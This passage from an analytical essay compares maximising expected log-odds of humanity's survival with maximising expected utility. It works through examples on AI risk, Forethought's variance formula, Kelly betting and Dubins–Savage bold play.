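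This also breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. A flat 1% chance of survival is better than a hopeless world and worse than a flat 50% chance, so some mixture of those two should be exactly as good as the 1%. But any mixture that includes the hopeless world, even with a probability of one in a trillion, scores minus infinity.

Extremely small probabilities still have an enormous effect on the average log-odds even if exact zeros and ones are left out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is nearly hopeless, with a survival probability of 1 in 10³⁰, and a 90% chance that the survival probability is 1%. Raising the 1 in 10³⁰ to 1 in 10²⁰ adds 3.3 bits to the average. Raising the 1% to about 11.5% adds the same amount. The first change makes practically no difference to whether anyone survives, while the second raises the overall survival probability by more than nine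 percentage points.

Anyone who averages log-odds therefore has to decide which uncertainties separate worlds and which are part of the survival probability within a world. The reader raised this question too, asking whether uncertainty about logic should be treated like uncertainty about quantum events or about one's own place in the world.

An asteroid that might hit the Earth shows why this is difficult. Whether it hits depends almost entirely on its present position and velocity, which astronomers can measure only roughly. They might put the probability of a miss at 99%, but nothing about the asteroid determines whether they should treat their measurement error as chance or treat every possible path as a separate world. In the first case, there is one world with log-odds of +6.63. In the second, the asteroid hits in some worlds and misses in the others, so the average log-odds are undefined.

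Uncertainty about what follows logically from known facts causes the same problem. Whether a piece of safety software contains a fatal error follows from its code, even if no one has worked it out. Treating each possible answer as a separate world could again push p to 0 or 1. Only a truly random event, as many physicists take radioactive decay to be, would give a world an intermediate survival probability that no further description could remove. The source of the uncertainty doesn't matter to someone maximising expected utility, because a 1% chance of catastrophe counts the same whether it comes from missing data, unfinished reasoning or a random event.

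Many people do treat known and unknown chances differently. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, they would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Expected log-odds don't capture that preference. If the unknown urn is equally likely to have 30 or 70 winning balls, its log-odds average to zero, the same as for the urn with 50. If it is equally likely to have 60 or 90, its expected log-odds are higher than those of an urn known to have 75.

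### A unit or an objective

In reply to the objection, the reader who compared bits to dollars pointed out that counting progress in bits doesn't commit anyone to any of these choices. Another comment compared improving the log-odds to WalkSAT, an algorithm for problems in which many constraints must hold at once. WalkSAT changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of constraints that fail, although only a solution with no failures is useful. Log-odds might similarly help people search for better plans, even if they ultimately care about the probability of survival.

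The comparison with money also shows where the objection applies. A gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of their money breaks none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because, as *Weird Things About Money* explains, the logarithm only rescales money into utility. An amount of money is an outcome, and a person may value outcomes however they like. A survival probability belongs to a lottery between two outcomes. Rescaling the utilities of survival and catastrophe changes the size of the stakes but leaves expected utility linear in p. (Averages of logarithms have other defenders too, who argue from repeated bets or from a theory called geometric rationality.)

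Someone could make the survival probability part of the outcome by caring about how good a chance people had given themselves before they died. Some of Yudkowsky's post reads this way, as when he writes that it would look better on humanity's tombstone if the managers of an AI project had received a serious warning before going ahead. Someone who valued this for its own sake could average log-odds without violating reduction, since two deaths after different amounts of effort would be different outcomes. But they would sometimes have to give up a real chance of survival for a more dignified death.

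The post doesn't ask anyone to make that trade. Yudkowsky rejects desperate schemes and lying on the grounds that they would make survival less likely. One defender described maximising dignity as a way of telling people to maximise the probability of surviving and building a flourishing civilisation, worded to discourage wishful thinking. Another reader asked how it differed from "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome. The reply was that it is the same rule with some added beliefs about the situation, including that most plans that seem to offer a small but attractive chance of success don't really offer one, and that modest steps, though not enough to save anyone by themselves, can make an unexpected opportunity more likely to work out.

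On that reading, the score is the log-odds of the overall survival probability, and the objections in this section no longer apply. Averaging the probabilities first gives two urns the same score as one. It also ranks the lottery above the flat 0.5%, and the flat 96% above its riskier alternative. Dividing a world into finer possibilities does not change the score, which is infinite only if the overall survival probability is exactly 0 or 1. Finding out which plan to use scores −7.37, compared with −7.50 for staying ignorant. The reader who made the objection accepted that log-odds could be used this way to evaluate policies chosen at a single moment, since that amounts to maximising the probability of success.

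Suppose people who use log-odds to track their progress over time put their survival probability at 0.55%, and are equally likely to discover that it is really 1% or 0.1%. They would gain 0.87 bits from the first discovery and lose 2.47 from the second, so they should expect no change in the probability but a loss of 0.8 bits. A research group that added up its bits from year to year could therefore expect its total to fall as it learned more, even if its work was useful. To measure what the work achieved, the group would have to compare the overall log-odds with and without it, using the same information for both.

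## Which possible worlds deserve the effort

People who think survival is unlikely are seldom certain of it. They may think the problem is probably far beyond them but could be easier than it looks. They then have to choose between work that would help in the world they expect and work that would help in the less likely world where survival is within reach. Maximizing expected utility and maximizing expected log-odds can lead to opposite choices.

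### Two rules for dividing effort

Suppose there are several possible worlds. Each has a probability, w, and a survival probability, p. Let k be the number of bits that one unit of effort adds to the log-odds in that world. When the effort is small, it raises p by k × p(1 − p) × ln 2. This does any good only if the world turns out to be the real one, so the gain in overall survival probability is

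w × k × p(1 − p) × ln 2.

The factor ln 2, about 0.69, appears because bits are base-2 units. It is the same for every world, so someone maximising expected utility can ignore it and rank worlds by w × k × p(1 − p). Someone maximising expected log-odds, the weighted average of the log-odds, ranks worlds by w × k.

The rules differ by a factor of p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic success curve, which is greatest at 50%. A comment on Yudkowsky's 2022 post first drew this contrast. The commenter pointed out that expected value favours actions that succeed if people's model is wrong and they are really nearer the middle of the curve, where survival is easier to influence. A logarithmic measure gives little reason to favour those actions, because the same work adds the same log-odds anywhere on the curve. The commenter did not find the measure compelling and suspected it was a way to justify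 working on alignment when success looked almost impossible.

In an invented example, the mainline (the scenario a person thinks most likely) has a probability of 90% and a survival probability of 0.001%. A favourable scenario has a probability of 10% and a survival probability of 30%. The table shows the effect of one extra bit in each scenario.

| | Mainline | Favourable scenario |
|---|---|---|
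| Probability of the scenario | 90% | 10% |
| Survival probability within it | 0.001% | 30% |
| Survival probability after one more bit | 0.002% | 46.2% |
| Gain in overall survival probability | 0.0009 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
| Gain in overall log-odds | 0.0004 bits | 0.65 bits |
| Gain in expected log-odds | 0.9 bits | 0.1 bits |

Gaining a bit in the favourable scenario raises the overall survival probability about 1,800 times as much as gaining a bit on the mainline. Someone maximising expected log-odds would still choose the mainline, because it is nine times as likely.

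Overall log-odds give the same answer as expected utility, as they do in any single choice, because both options start from the same overall survival probability of about 3%.

Expected utility therefore gives more support to staking effort on an improbable favourable scenario, and only averaging log-odds across worlds counts against it. Yudkowsky introduced log-odds in a post that warned against plans built on improbable assumptions, but his objections to such plans are practical, and none requires averaging log-odds.

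The favourable scenario could be much less likely and still deserve the effort. With the same two survival probabilities, a bit gained there adds more to overall survival than a bit gained on the mainline, as long as the scenario's probability exceeds about 1 in 16,000. The answer is also insensitive to k. If some effort would add a full bit on the mainline, it would only have to add about 0.0006 bits in the favourable scenario to be equally valuable. Estimates of the scenario's probability and of k can therefore both be badly wrong without changing the decision.

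They do need to be right that effort can change the outcome in the favourable scenario. If survival there were 99.999% likely instead of 30%, p(1 − p) would be as small as it is on the mainline. Under both rules, the mainline would then be the better place to work because it is more likely.

Very large efforts can also make the mainline the better choice. Near the bottom of the curve, each bit adds about twice as much to p as the one before, so 11 bits on the mainline are worth slightly more than the first bit in the favourable scenario. Work on the favourable scenario can add at most 7 percentage points, since it has a 10% probability and survival within it is already 30% likely. Adding 14 bits would gain about 12.7 percentage points on the mainline, compared with 7.0 in the favourable scenario. But 14 bits means multiplying the odds by more than 16,000. Gains on that scale might matter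 to someone planning for a whole research field, but hardly to one person deciding what to work on.

### Work that helps in every world

Much useful work is not aimed at a particular world. Training more researchers, for example, could help whether a problem is hard or easy. If a unit of effort adds the same k bits in every world, the gain in overall survival probability is k × ln 2 times the weighted average of p(1 − p). That average is

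Σ w × p(1 − p) = Σ w × p − Σ w × p²

= P − (P² + Var(p))

= P(1 − P) − Var(p).

Here P is the overall survival probability, and Var(p) is the variance of p across the worlds, which is the weighted average of (p − P)². The second line follows because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance.

If every world has the same survival probability, the variance is zero and the gain from the effort is the largest possible for that value of P. Any difference between the worlds lowers the gain. The variance reaches its maximum, P(1 − P), when every world has a survival probability of either 0 or 1, and adding a few bits then produces no gain.

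This explains why one more bit in each world added only 0.6 bits overall in the earlier example, where survival probabilities of 1% and 50% were equally likely. The product P(1 − P) is 0.190 and the variance is 0.060, so uncertainty about which world is real removes about a third of the effect of a small effort, and slightly more of the effect of a whole bit.

The variance formula comes from *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that writes about humanity's long-term prospects. The paper introduces the formula with two city council votes. In both, a campaigner wants a bill to pass and gives it a 50% chance. In the open vote, the members are undecided and will judge for themselves. In the mayor's vote, the campaigner suspects that the mayor has already taken a strong position and that most members will follow, but doesn't know which side the mayor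 is on. Lobbying looks much more useful in the open vote, although the probability of success is the same.

Suppose the council has nine members, a majority decides, and lobbying can turn one opponent into a supporter. Lobbying then changes the result only if exactly four members would otherwise have supported the bill. In the open vote, where each member is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of that is about 25%. In the mayor's vote, if each member has a 95% chance of following the mayor, it is about 0.03%. Lobbying therefore does nearly 800 times as much good in the open vote.

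Ranking the two votes by expected log-odds reverses their order. In the open vote, the extra supporter raises the chance of success from 50% to about 75%, which adds 1.6 bits. In the mayor's vote, the extra supporter adds 4.3 bits if the mayor opposes the bill and 4.9 if the mayor supports it, because one changed vote makes an extremely unlikely upset many times more or less likely. The average is 4.6 bits, so someone maximising expected log-odds would lobby in the mayor's vote, even though lobbying there almost never changes the outcome.

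People who agree that survival is very unlikely can differ in the same way. Suppose three people all put the overall probability of survival at about 3%. The first thinks survival has a 3% chance in every possible world, the second has the beliefs in the earlier table, and the third thinks survival is almost impossible in some worlds and almost guaranteed in the others. Each considers a project that would add one bit in every world.

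| Beliefs | Overall survival probability | Gain in overall survival probability | Gain in overall log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% in every world | 3% | 2.8 percentage points | 1 bit |
| 90% chance of 0.001%, 10% chance of 30% | 3% | 1.6 percentage points | 0.65 bits |
| 97% chance of 0.001%, 3% chance of 99.9% | 3% | 0.0025 percentage points | 0.001 bits |

The project adds one bit to the expected log-odds in all three cases. But someone who thinks the matter is almost settled has little reason to take part. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an open contest has more than half as much reason as someone certain of the 3% figure. For this second person, over 99.9% of the gain comes from the favourable scenario, even though the project raises the log-odds by the same amount on the mainline.

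An estimate of p alone therefore isn't enough to decide whether general work is worthwhile. People who say that humanity has a 3% chance should also say which possible worlds make up that 3%. If they are mostly worlds where the danger was never serious, the 3% gives almost no reason to think general work would help.

### How much uncertainty costs

Forethought uses the formula to ask whether humanity's chance of "flourishing" is already more or less settled. It defines flourishing as reaching a mostly great future, assuming that humanity survives. If we ran many copies of today's civilisation with slight, unnoticeable differences in their starting conditions, the share of surviving copies that flourish might be close to zero or close to one, and no one knows which.

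The size of the loss depends on how people spread their beliefs over that share. Forethought argues that spreading them evenly from 0% to 100% is overconfident, because it makes a chance below 1 in 10,000 about a thousand times less plausible than one between 45% and 55%. Forethought starts instead from the Jeffreys prior, a standard distribution for an unknown probability that puts more weight near 0 and 1. Compared with knowing that the chance is 50%, the average of p(1 − p) is a third lower with an even spread and half as large with the Jeffreys prior.

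Even much wider uncertainty reduces the expected benefit of effort less than one might expect. Suppose the odds could be anywhere from 10,000 to 1 against to 10,000 to 1 in favour, with every doubling equally likely. The average of p(1 − p) is then 0.054, which is 78% lower than the 0.25 for a known 50% chance. Widening the range to a million to one in each direction increases the loss only to 86%. Most possible worlds are practically settled, but the few in the middle are so responsive to effort that they keep the average from falling much further.

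Forethought's best guess puts most of the weight close to zero, some across the middle and a small amount near one. On that guess, uncertainty makes work on flourishing about 60% less effective than it would be if people knew the chance exactly. The loss for survival is smaller, partly because nuclear near misses are evidence that survival isn't guaranteed, and because it isn't hard to imagine how humanity might survive. The adjustment therefore roughly doubles how promising work on survival looks relative to work on flourishing. These are personal guesses about very abstract categories, and Forethought is cautious about drawing large conclusions from them. The more useful finding is that uncertainty over difficulty can reduce the value of effort by a factor of two or three without making it negligible.

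That reassurance depends on giving some probability to the middle of the curve. The third person in the table above gives it almost none, so a small effort is worth over 99.8% less to them than to someone who is certain of the 3%. For pessimists, the value of a small effort therefore depends mostly on how much probability they give to worlds that could go either way. A few percentage points there matter more than further detail about worlds where success or failure is nearly certain.

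The formula also assumes that effort adds the same number of bits in every world. Forethought notes that the formula generally fails if k depends on p, as it does in the nine-member council. People then have to use the longer calculation and give each world its own k.

The choice of what counts as a world matters here too, as it did for expected log-odds. If worlds are described so fully that every p is 0 or 1, the formula wrongly implies that no effort matters, even in the open council vote, because it assumes that effort adds a fixed number of bits to infinite log-odds. If the vote is going to fail with exactly four supporters, winning over one opponent still turns certain failure into certain success. The chance of a four-vote result is about 25% whether the members are still undecided or have privately made up their minds. Expected utility depends on the probability that effort would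 change the outcome, and dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't change that probability.

Forethought avoids this problem by defining the chance of success as the share of many nearly identical civilisations that succeed. It acknowledges that using this share to judge how much effort can achieve is contentious. The share is informative only if small accidental differences between the civilisations resemble the differences that deliberate work would make. For example, a member's illness might easily change the result of a council vote that lobbying could not change at all.

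### Weighting scenarios or conditioning on them

Planners often simplify these calculations by ignoring worlds they can't affect. A 2023 forum post describes three kinds of scenario for aligning AI: easy ones, where success is nearly guaranteed; hopeless ones, where failure is nearly guaranteed; and effortful ones, where the outcome is uncertain. Since further work seems pointless in the easy and hopeless scenarios, planners may proceed as if an effortful one were certain. This is conditioning on a scenario, and the post links it closely to playing to one's outs, which *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends.

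The post calls this half right. It argues that people should give more attention to scenarios they can influence, but by weighting the scenarios instead of conditioning on one of them. This means separately estimating how plausible each scenario is and how much difference effort would make in it, then multiplying the two estimates. In the notation used here, plausibility is w and the effect of effort is k × p(1 − p), so weighting by impact is the same as the expected utility rule.

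Conditioning on the scenario where effort achieves most leaves w out of that product, while maximising expected log-odds leaves out p(1 − p). These two methods and the full product can therefore each favour a different project, as in an invented example with three scenarios. There is a 70% chance that the problem is hopeless, with a survival probability of 0.001%; a 25% chance that it is hard, with a survival probability of 5%; and a 5% chance that it is even, with a survival probability of 50%. One project adds one bit of log-odds only in the hopeless scenario, and another adds one bit only in the even scenario. A broader project adds one bit in the hard scenario and half a bit in the even one.

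| Project | Gain in overall survival probability | Gain in expected log-odds | Gain if the even scenario were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless scenario only | 0.0007 percentage points | 0.70 bits | 0 |
| Hard and even scenarios | 1.56 percentage points | 0.28 bits | 8.6 percentage points |
| Even scenario only | 0.83 percentage points | 0.05 bits | 16.7 percentage points |

The broader project is the best choice for anyone who wants to survive. Someone maximising expected log-odds would instead choose the project for the hopeless scenario. A planner who assumed the even scenario would choose the project designed for it and give up nearly half of the available gain, because the hard scenario is harder to influence but five times as likely.

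Conditioning does no such harm in the earlier two-scenario example, because nearly all the available gain lies in the favourable scenario. A planner who ignored the mainline would still choose the right work. Conditioning is risky when several scenarios offer comparable gains and call for different work. A planner can't tell whether that is the case without first weighting the scenarios at least roughly.

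### A model of political appetite

The 2023 post illustrates weighting with a model of the political appetite for regulating AI, on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10. Low values are more plausible, so the probability density falls linearly from its peak at 0 to zero at 10. Effort achieves most in the middle of the scale, because with too little appetite any regulation that passes will be inadequate, and with plenty, adequate regulation will pass anyway. The post represents this with a logistic curve centred on 5 with a scale of 1.5, and uses the slope of the curve as the effect of effort.

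Multiplying the plausibility by the slope gives the value of effort at each level of appetite. The post reports that the peak moves from 5 to about 4.6, and that two-thirds of the available impact lies between 4 and 6, a range with a probability of only 20%.

The 20% figure is correct for that distribution, but the other two don't follow from the stated scale. The impact at appetite x is proportional to (10 − x) times the slope of the logistic curve. With a scale of 1.5, this peaks at about 4.2, and only 35% of the impact lies between 4 and 6. No other scale produces both reported figures.

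| Scale of the logistic curve | Appetite where effort is most valuable | Share of impact between 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, as stated | 4.2 | 35% |
| 1.03 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 0.67 | 4.8 | 64% |
| 0.62 | 4.8 | 67% |

If the 1.5 were meant as the curve's steepness, which is the reciprocal of its scale, the scale would be 0.67. That reading would nearly explain the two-thirds, but it would put the peak at 4.8.

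The corrected figures support weighting more strongly than the reported ones do. If two-thirds of the impact lay between 4 and 6, a planner who considered only that range would overlook a third of it. With the stated scale, the planner would overlook about two-thirds, because nearly half of the total lies below 4 and another 17% lies above 6. Effort achieves less at each level below 4, but those levels are much more likely.

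In the model, if effort adds the same number of bits at every level of appetite, someone maximising expected log-odds would plan for an appetite of 0, because it is the most plausible value. Someone who conditioned on being able to make a difference would plan for 5, and someone maximising expected utility would concentrate on values around 4.2. The spread around these values matters more than the exact values, since a policy that works only at exactly 4.2 would be of little use.

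The post also compares the two tails. The effect of effort falls equally fast on both sides of 5, so it is the same at an appetite of 2 as at 8. But an appetite of 2 is four times as plausible, so effort there is worth four times as much in expectation, whatever the scale of the logistic curve.

### Keeping the other scenarios in view

Weighting also lets people discover that they have misjudged a scenario. In an example from the 2023 post, someone devotes most of their effort to a world with a 5% probability because they can achieve a lot there. They then learn that they could achieve just as much in a seemingly intractable world with a 10% probability. They should now move their effort to the more likely world, where it is worth twice as much. But if they had stopped thinking about that world, they might never have found out that they could influence it. Spending some time exploring unpromising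 scenarios can therefore be worthwhile, even if direct work on them isn't.

The weights can also reflect how much survival is worth in each world. Forethought treats the value of the future as roughly the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of flourishing afterwards, so preventing a catastrophe is worth more in worlds where flourishing is likely. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and the chance of flourishing after survival is 10% in the first and 50% in the second. One programme adds 2 percentage points to survival in the first world, and another adds 1 percentage point in the second. The second programme adds half as much to the overall chance of survival, but two and a half times as much to the chance of surviving and flourishing.

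Forethought's rule of thumb is that when working on one of several factors that multiply together, people should act optimistically about the others. This resembles conditioning on a favourable scenario, but it is justified because success is worth more there. But if the probability of the favourable world in this example fell from 50% to below about 29%, the programme for the world with poor prospects would become the better choice.

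Finally, weighting scenarios by their probability shows how much a plan is worth in absolute terms. In the two-scenario example, a planner who treated the favourable scenario as certain would value one bit of progress at 16 percentage points of survival instead of 1.6. This error wouldn't affect a choice between projects that help only in that scenario, because it multiplies all their gains by ten. It would matter when the planner compared the work with other things they cared about. A card player with a slim chance of winning makes this kind of comparison when deciding whether to resign and do something more enjoyable.

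## One long shot or many small gains

People can put all their limited effort into one plan or spread it over several. They can also take one large risk now, or make small improvements for as long as they keep getting the chance. The better choice depends on how the plans combine and how many chances are left.

### Plans in parallel

Suppose two independent plans each have a 1% chance of working, and we can divide four bits of effort between them. Spending all four bits on one plan multiplies its odds by 16 and raises its chance to 13.9%. Spending two bits on each plan raises both chances to 3.9%. The table shows the resulting survival probabilities for four bits and for ten.

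| Bits available | Survival requires | All on one plan | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Either plan | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| 4 | Both plans | 0.139% | 0.151% |
| 10 | Either plan | 91% | 43% |
| 10 | Both plans | 0.91% | 6.0% |

If either plan alone is enough, concentrating the effort on one roughly doubles the chance of survival compared with splitting it, because returns increase near the bottom of the logistic curve. The first bit put into a plan adds 1.0 percentage point to its chance, the second adds 1.9, the third 3.6 and the fourth 6.4. Splitting the effort gives each plan only two bits, so neither gets the larger gains from the third and fourth.

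If survival requires both plans to work, putting all ten bits into one plan helps little. That plan becomes 91% likely to work, but the other still has only a 1% chance, so the chance of survival is at most 1%.

Both results follow from the odds. If o₁ and o₂ are the odds that each plan works, the odds of survival are

o₁ + o₂ + o₁o₂ if either plan is enough, and

o₁o₂ / (1 + o₁ + o₂) if survival requires both.

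Each bit doubles one of the two odds, so the product o₁o₂ is the same however people divide the bits. Only the sum o₁ + o₂ changes, and it is larger when the two odds are further apart. A larger sum raises the chance that at least one plan succeeds but lowers the chance that both do. This is true anywhere on the logistic curve, even above 50%, where each further bit adds less to a plan's own chance of success. Someone with a little more effort to give should therefore put it into the most promising of several alternatives, but into the least likely of several necessary conditions.

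The two plans gain a total of four bits in every version of the four-bit example. But when either plan is enough for success, the overall log-odds rise by 3.1 bits if one plan gets all four bits and by 2.0 if each plan gets two.

The case for concentration doesn't depend on the plans being independent. If the less likely plan could work only in worlds where the other one works too, the survival probability would be 13.9% with concentration and 3.9% with a split. If the two could never both work, the figures would be 14.9% and 7.8%.

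The advantage of concentrating effort depends on further effort continuing to add enough bits. The second half of the effort may achieve less than the first. In the four-bit example, concentration wins as long as the second half adds more than about 0.8 bits, rather than the 2 bits assumed. Under Tullock's contest formula with r equal to 1, concentration has no advantage because returns diminish from the start. If each of two plans has 10 units of effort against an opponent's 990, another 100 units give an 11.1% chance of survival when split equally and 10.9% when concentrated on one plan.

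### The gambler's defence of log-odds

Choices made one after another raise a different problem, because a failure now can affect what people can try later. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2022 post, someone replying to the charge of incoherence defended log-odds on these grounds. They argued that when the chance of survival is low, pursuing log-odds in the short term can make sense for the same reason that a gambler stakes only part of a bankroll. For this to apply, people should expect more opportunities to improve their log-odds, they should not expect later opportunities to add a large amount of probability at once, and the horizon should be long enough for returns to start diminishing.

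Its example was a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the bankroll and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. The bet has a positive expected return, but a gambler who expects many more favourable bets shouldn't risk everything on this one. A follow-up comment said that people should aim to improve absolute probabilities in the long term, and log-odds only until they leave the low, flat part of the success curve. On this view, log-odds are a rule of thumb for someone who ultimately wants to maximise the chance of survival.

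The rule for gamblers is the Kelly criterion, which John Larry Kelly published in 1956. A gambler who follows it chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. *The Kelly Criterion* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a casino that pays even money. Someone who starts with $100 and stakes $1 on heads 300 times can expect to win $60, with little danger of going broke.

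To do better, let f be the fraction of their wealth that they stake each time and w the chance of winning. The average gain in bits per bet is

w × log₂(1 + f) + (1 − w) × log₂(1 − f)

which is greatest when f = 2w − 1. For the 60% coin, that is a stake of 20%. After 300 bets, someone who follows this rule and wins the expected 180 times has about $42,000. Someone who stakes everything each time has a higher average result, but their chance of not being broke is less than 1 in 10⁶⁶.

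The logarithm appears because each bet multiplies wealth, so the logarithm of final wealth is a sum of many separate gains and losses. Over a long series of bets, their average settles close to its expected value, and a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone who consistently stakes a different fraction.

Kelly isn't the right rule for everyone who bets repeatedly. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* counts "it's about repeated bets" among the bad arguments for the criterion. Someone who cares only about average wealth should stake everything on every favourable bet, because the tiny chance of an enormous fortune outweighs all the bankruptcies. Most people refuse because they don't value a second billion dollars as much as the first. But under expected utility, every percentage point of survival probability is worth the same.

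### Testing the comparison

To apply the gambler's defence to survival, we need a counterpart to the bankroll. We can use the baseline, which is the probability of survival if all further work stopped now. Projects multiply this baseline by various factors, much as bets multiply wealth.

If the factors are independent, the expected final baseline is the starting baseline times the product of their means:

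E[final p] = p × E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[Xₙ].

Each round, people should choose the project with the highest mean factor, however much its results vary. No logarithm is involved.

In an invented example, the probability of survival starts at 0.001% and there are ten rounds of work. A cautious project multiplies it by 1.4. A risky one is equally likely to multiply it by 2.9 or cut it to a tenth, so its mean factor is 1.5. Ten cautious projects raise the probability to 0.029%. Ten risky ones raise it to 0.058% on average, twice as high, even though each loses an average of 0.9 bits of log-probability. About 95% of the time, the risky projects leave the probability lower than the cautious ones would.

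The result reverses if the baseline is 1%. Ten cautious projects then give a 29% chance of survival, while ten risky ones give about 3.5%. If nine or more of the risky projects succeeded, they would multiply the baseline by over 1,400, but a probability can't exceed 100%, so most of that gain is wasted. The case for caution depends on this ceiling, which is the reply's third condition.

A gambler with a fixed target faces the same kind of ceiling, because money beyond the target is worthless to them. Suppose the gambler has 1 unit of money, needs 1,024, and can make even-money bets that they win 51% of the time.

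With only ten bets left, they have to stake everything every time, because ten doublings are the only way to reach 1,024. This succeeds 0.12% of the time. With unlimited bets, they can stake 0.01 each time and succeed about 98% of the time, though it takes an average of five million bets. The table gives the best possible chance for various numbers of bets. (The middle three figures use the normal approximation.)

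| Bets left | Best chance of reaching 1,024 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 14% |
| 40,000 | 82% |
| Unlimited | Close to 100% |

A larger advantage shortens the wait. If the gambler won 60% of bets, about 100 bets would give them a 14% chance, and about 400 would give them an 82% chance. But a thousand bets at 51% give them less than a 1% chance, so having more chances later isn't enough by itself to make patience worthwhile.

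The other reason for caution is ruin. An essay about AI development applied Kelly betting to civilisation. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, some may die in accidents while everyone else ends up better off. If a bad outcome would instead kill everyone, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. The danger in the second case is that losing one bet also ends every later opportunity, and expected utility includes that loss without a logarithm.

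### One gamble against ten steady projects

In an invented example that combines the reply's conditions, the baseline is 0.1%. In each round, people can either complete a project that reliably adds one bit or take a gamble with a 5% chance of raising the baseline to 50% and a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

| Rounds left | Steady projects only | Gamble once, then steady projects | Gamble until it works, then steady projects |
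|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| 8 | 20.4% | 15.8% | 29.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 37.2% | 35.9% |

Someone maximising expected log-odds one round at a time would start with the steady project in every row, because the gamble adds only half a bit on average. That choice is a serious mistake when few rounds are left. With eight rounds left, it is right if the gamble is available only once, but wrong if people can keep trying it. With ten, steady work is better than gambling once or repeatedly.

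The gamble loses its advantage because the probability of survival can't exceed 100%. If the gamble works in the first of ten rounds, the nine remaining bits only raise that probability from 50% to 99.8%. If people never gamble, their last nine bits raise it from 0.2% to 50.6%. If they gamble once and fail, they miss the last doubling of the odds, which would have added about 17 percentage points.

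A gamble that also ruins later chances is worse still. If failure ended all further work, gambling in the first of ten rounds would give a survival probability of only 5.1%. With four rounds left, the gamble would still be worth taking, since it would raise the survival probability from 1.6% to 4.5% and put little later work at risk.

Maximizing expected utility gives the right choice in every row, as long as the calculation includes the later rounds. Log-odds are a useful shortcut here for people who have many rounds ahead and can't work through them all.

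### Bold play

So far the gambler has had favourable odds. In a 1965 book, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage asked how to reach a target when the odds are unfavourable. Shepp (2009) retells their problem with a gambler who must repay a debt to the mafia or be killed, and who can raise the money only at a casino. Dubins and Savage proved that the gambler can't do better than bold play, which means staking everything they have, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

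Suppose the gambler has 10 units and owes 80. Bold play requires three wins in a row. The alternative in the table is to stake one unit at a time at even money.

| Chance of winning each bet | Bold play | One unit at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 11.8% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 51% | 13.3% | 34.4% |

With a 49% chance of winning, the gambler loses an average of 2% of every unit staked. Bold play is best because it stakes the least in total, about 29 units on average, compared with about 416 when staking one unit at a time. With a 51% chance, the gambler gains an average of 2% of every unit staked, so the best strategy is to stake as much in total as possible before the game ends.

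*Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* describes an equilibrium with the same division. Two players bet against each other, and the player at a disadvantage plays boldly while the player with the advantage plays timidly.

Bold play is also still best after some changes that make the problem more like a real emergency. Chen (2012) reports that this is true for unfavourable even-money bets when inflation keeps raising the target. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) proves that it is also true when the number of bets is limited, provided that each bet wins at most half the time and pays no more than even money. A cap on stakes can change which strategy is best. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* finds that staking as much as the cap allows is best if the cap is a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the target, but not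 always if it is between these values.

People who think their prospects are getting worse may compare themselves to the gambler at the unfavourable casino. The comparison supports large risks only if ordinary work lowers the baseline on average, perhaps because a rival pulls further ahead in the meantime. If ordinary work raises the baseline even slightly, people with enough time should prefer many small steps.

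The casino also offers the same odds on large and small stakes, while a desperate plan may have much worse odds than ordinary work. This difference matters less when the small bets are unfavourable. Three large bets that each won 28% of the time would still give the debtor a slightly better chance than staking one unit at a time at 49%. If the small bets won 51% of the time, the large ones would have to win 70% of the time to match them.

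### Expecting the odds to improve

The critic who had called expected log-odds incoherent objected to the gambler's defence, arguing that anyone who expected to gain log-odds through repeated bets should already have raised their estimate. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Someone who is sure that they will put the chance of survival at 10% next year should put it at 10% today.

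The distinction between the baseline and the overall survival probability answers part of this. In the example with ten steady projects, the baseline rises by one bit each round, but the overall survival probability is 50.6% from the start because it already includes the later projects. Similarly, a gambler with 1 unit and 40,000 favourable bets ahead has only about 0.1% of the target but an 82% chance of reaching it. In both cases, one can expect the current position to improve without expecting good news. The critic allowed for something like this, suggesting that a model based on causes might not make the immediate update.

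But this defence works for people with many favourable chances ahead, whose overall probability of survival isn't tiny. A pessimist who puts the probability of survival at 0.1%, after allowing for all future work, is more like a gambler with ten bets left, who should stake everything.

A person might instead be unsure whether the later chances will come. Suppose, in the case of the one-time gamble, that there will be either ten rounds of work or only the present one. The steady project is the better first choice only if the chance of ten rounds is above about 15%. At that threshold, the overall survival probability is already nearly 8%, so someone who thinks it is far lower can't justify turning down this gamble by pointing to later opportunities.

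They could still reject it because they don't believe such a gamble exists. If the chance of reaching 50% were 1 in 1,000 instead of 5%, the gamble would add 0.05 percentage points in a single round, while the steady project would add 0.1. Steady work would then have higher expected utility even with no later rounds, so they wouldn't need log-odds to justify choosing it.

In his post, Yudkowsky expected a handful of projects to contribute a few more bits while other news made the situation look worse, and he added that good Bayesians would already have allowed for the bad news. A handful of projects isn't a long series of favourable bets either, so the comparison with a bankroll has little support.

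### Geometric rationality

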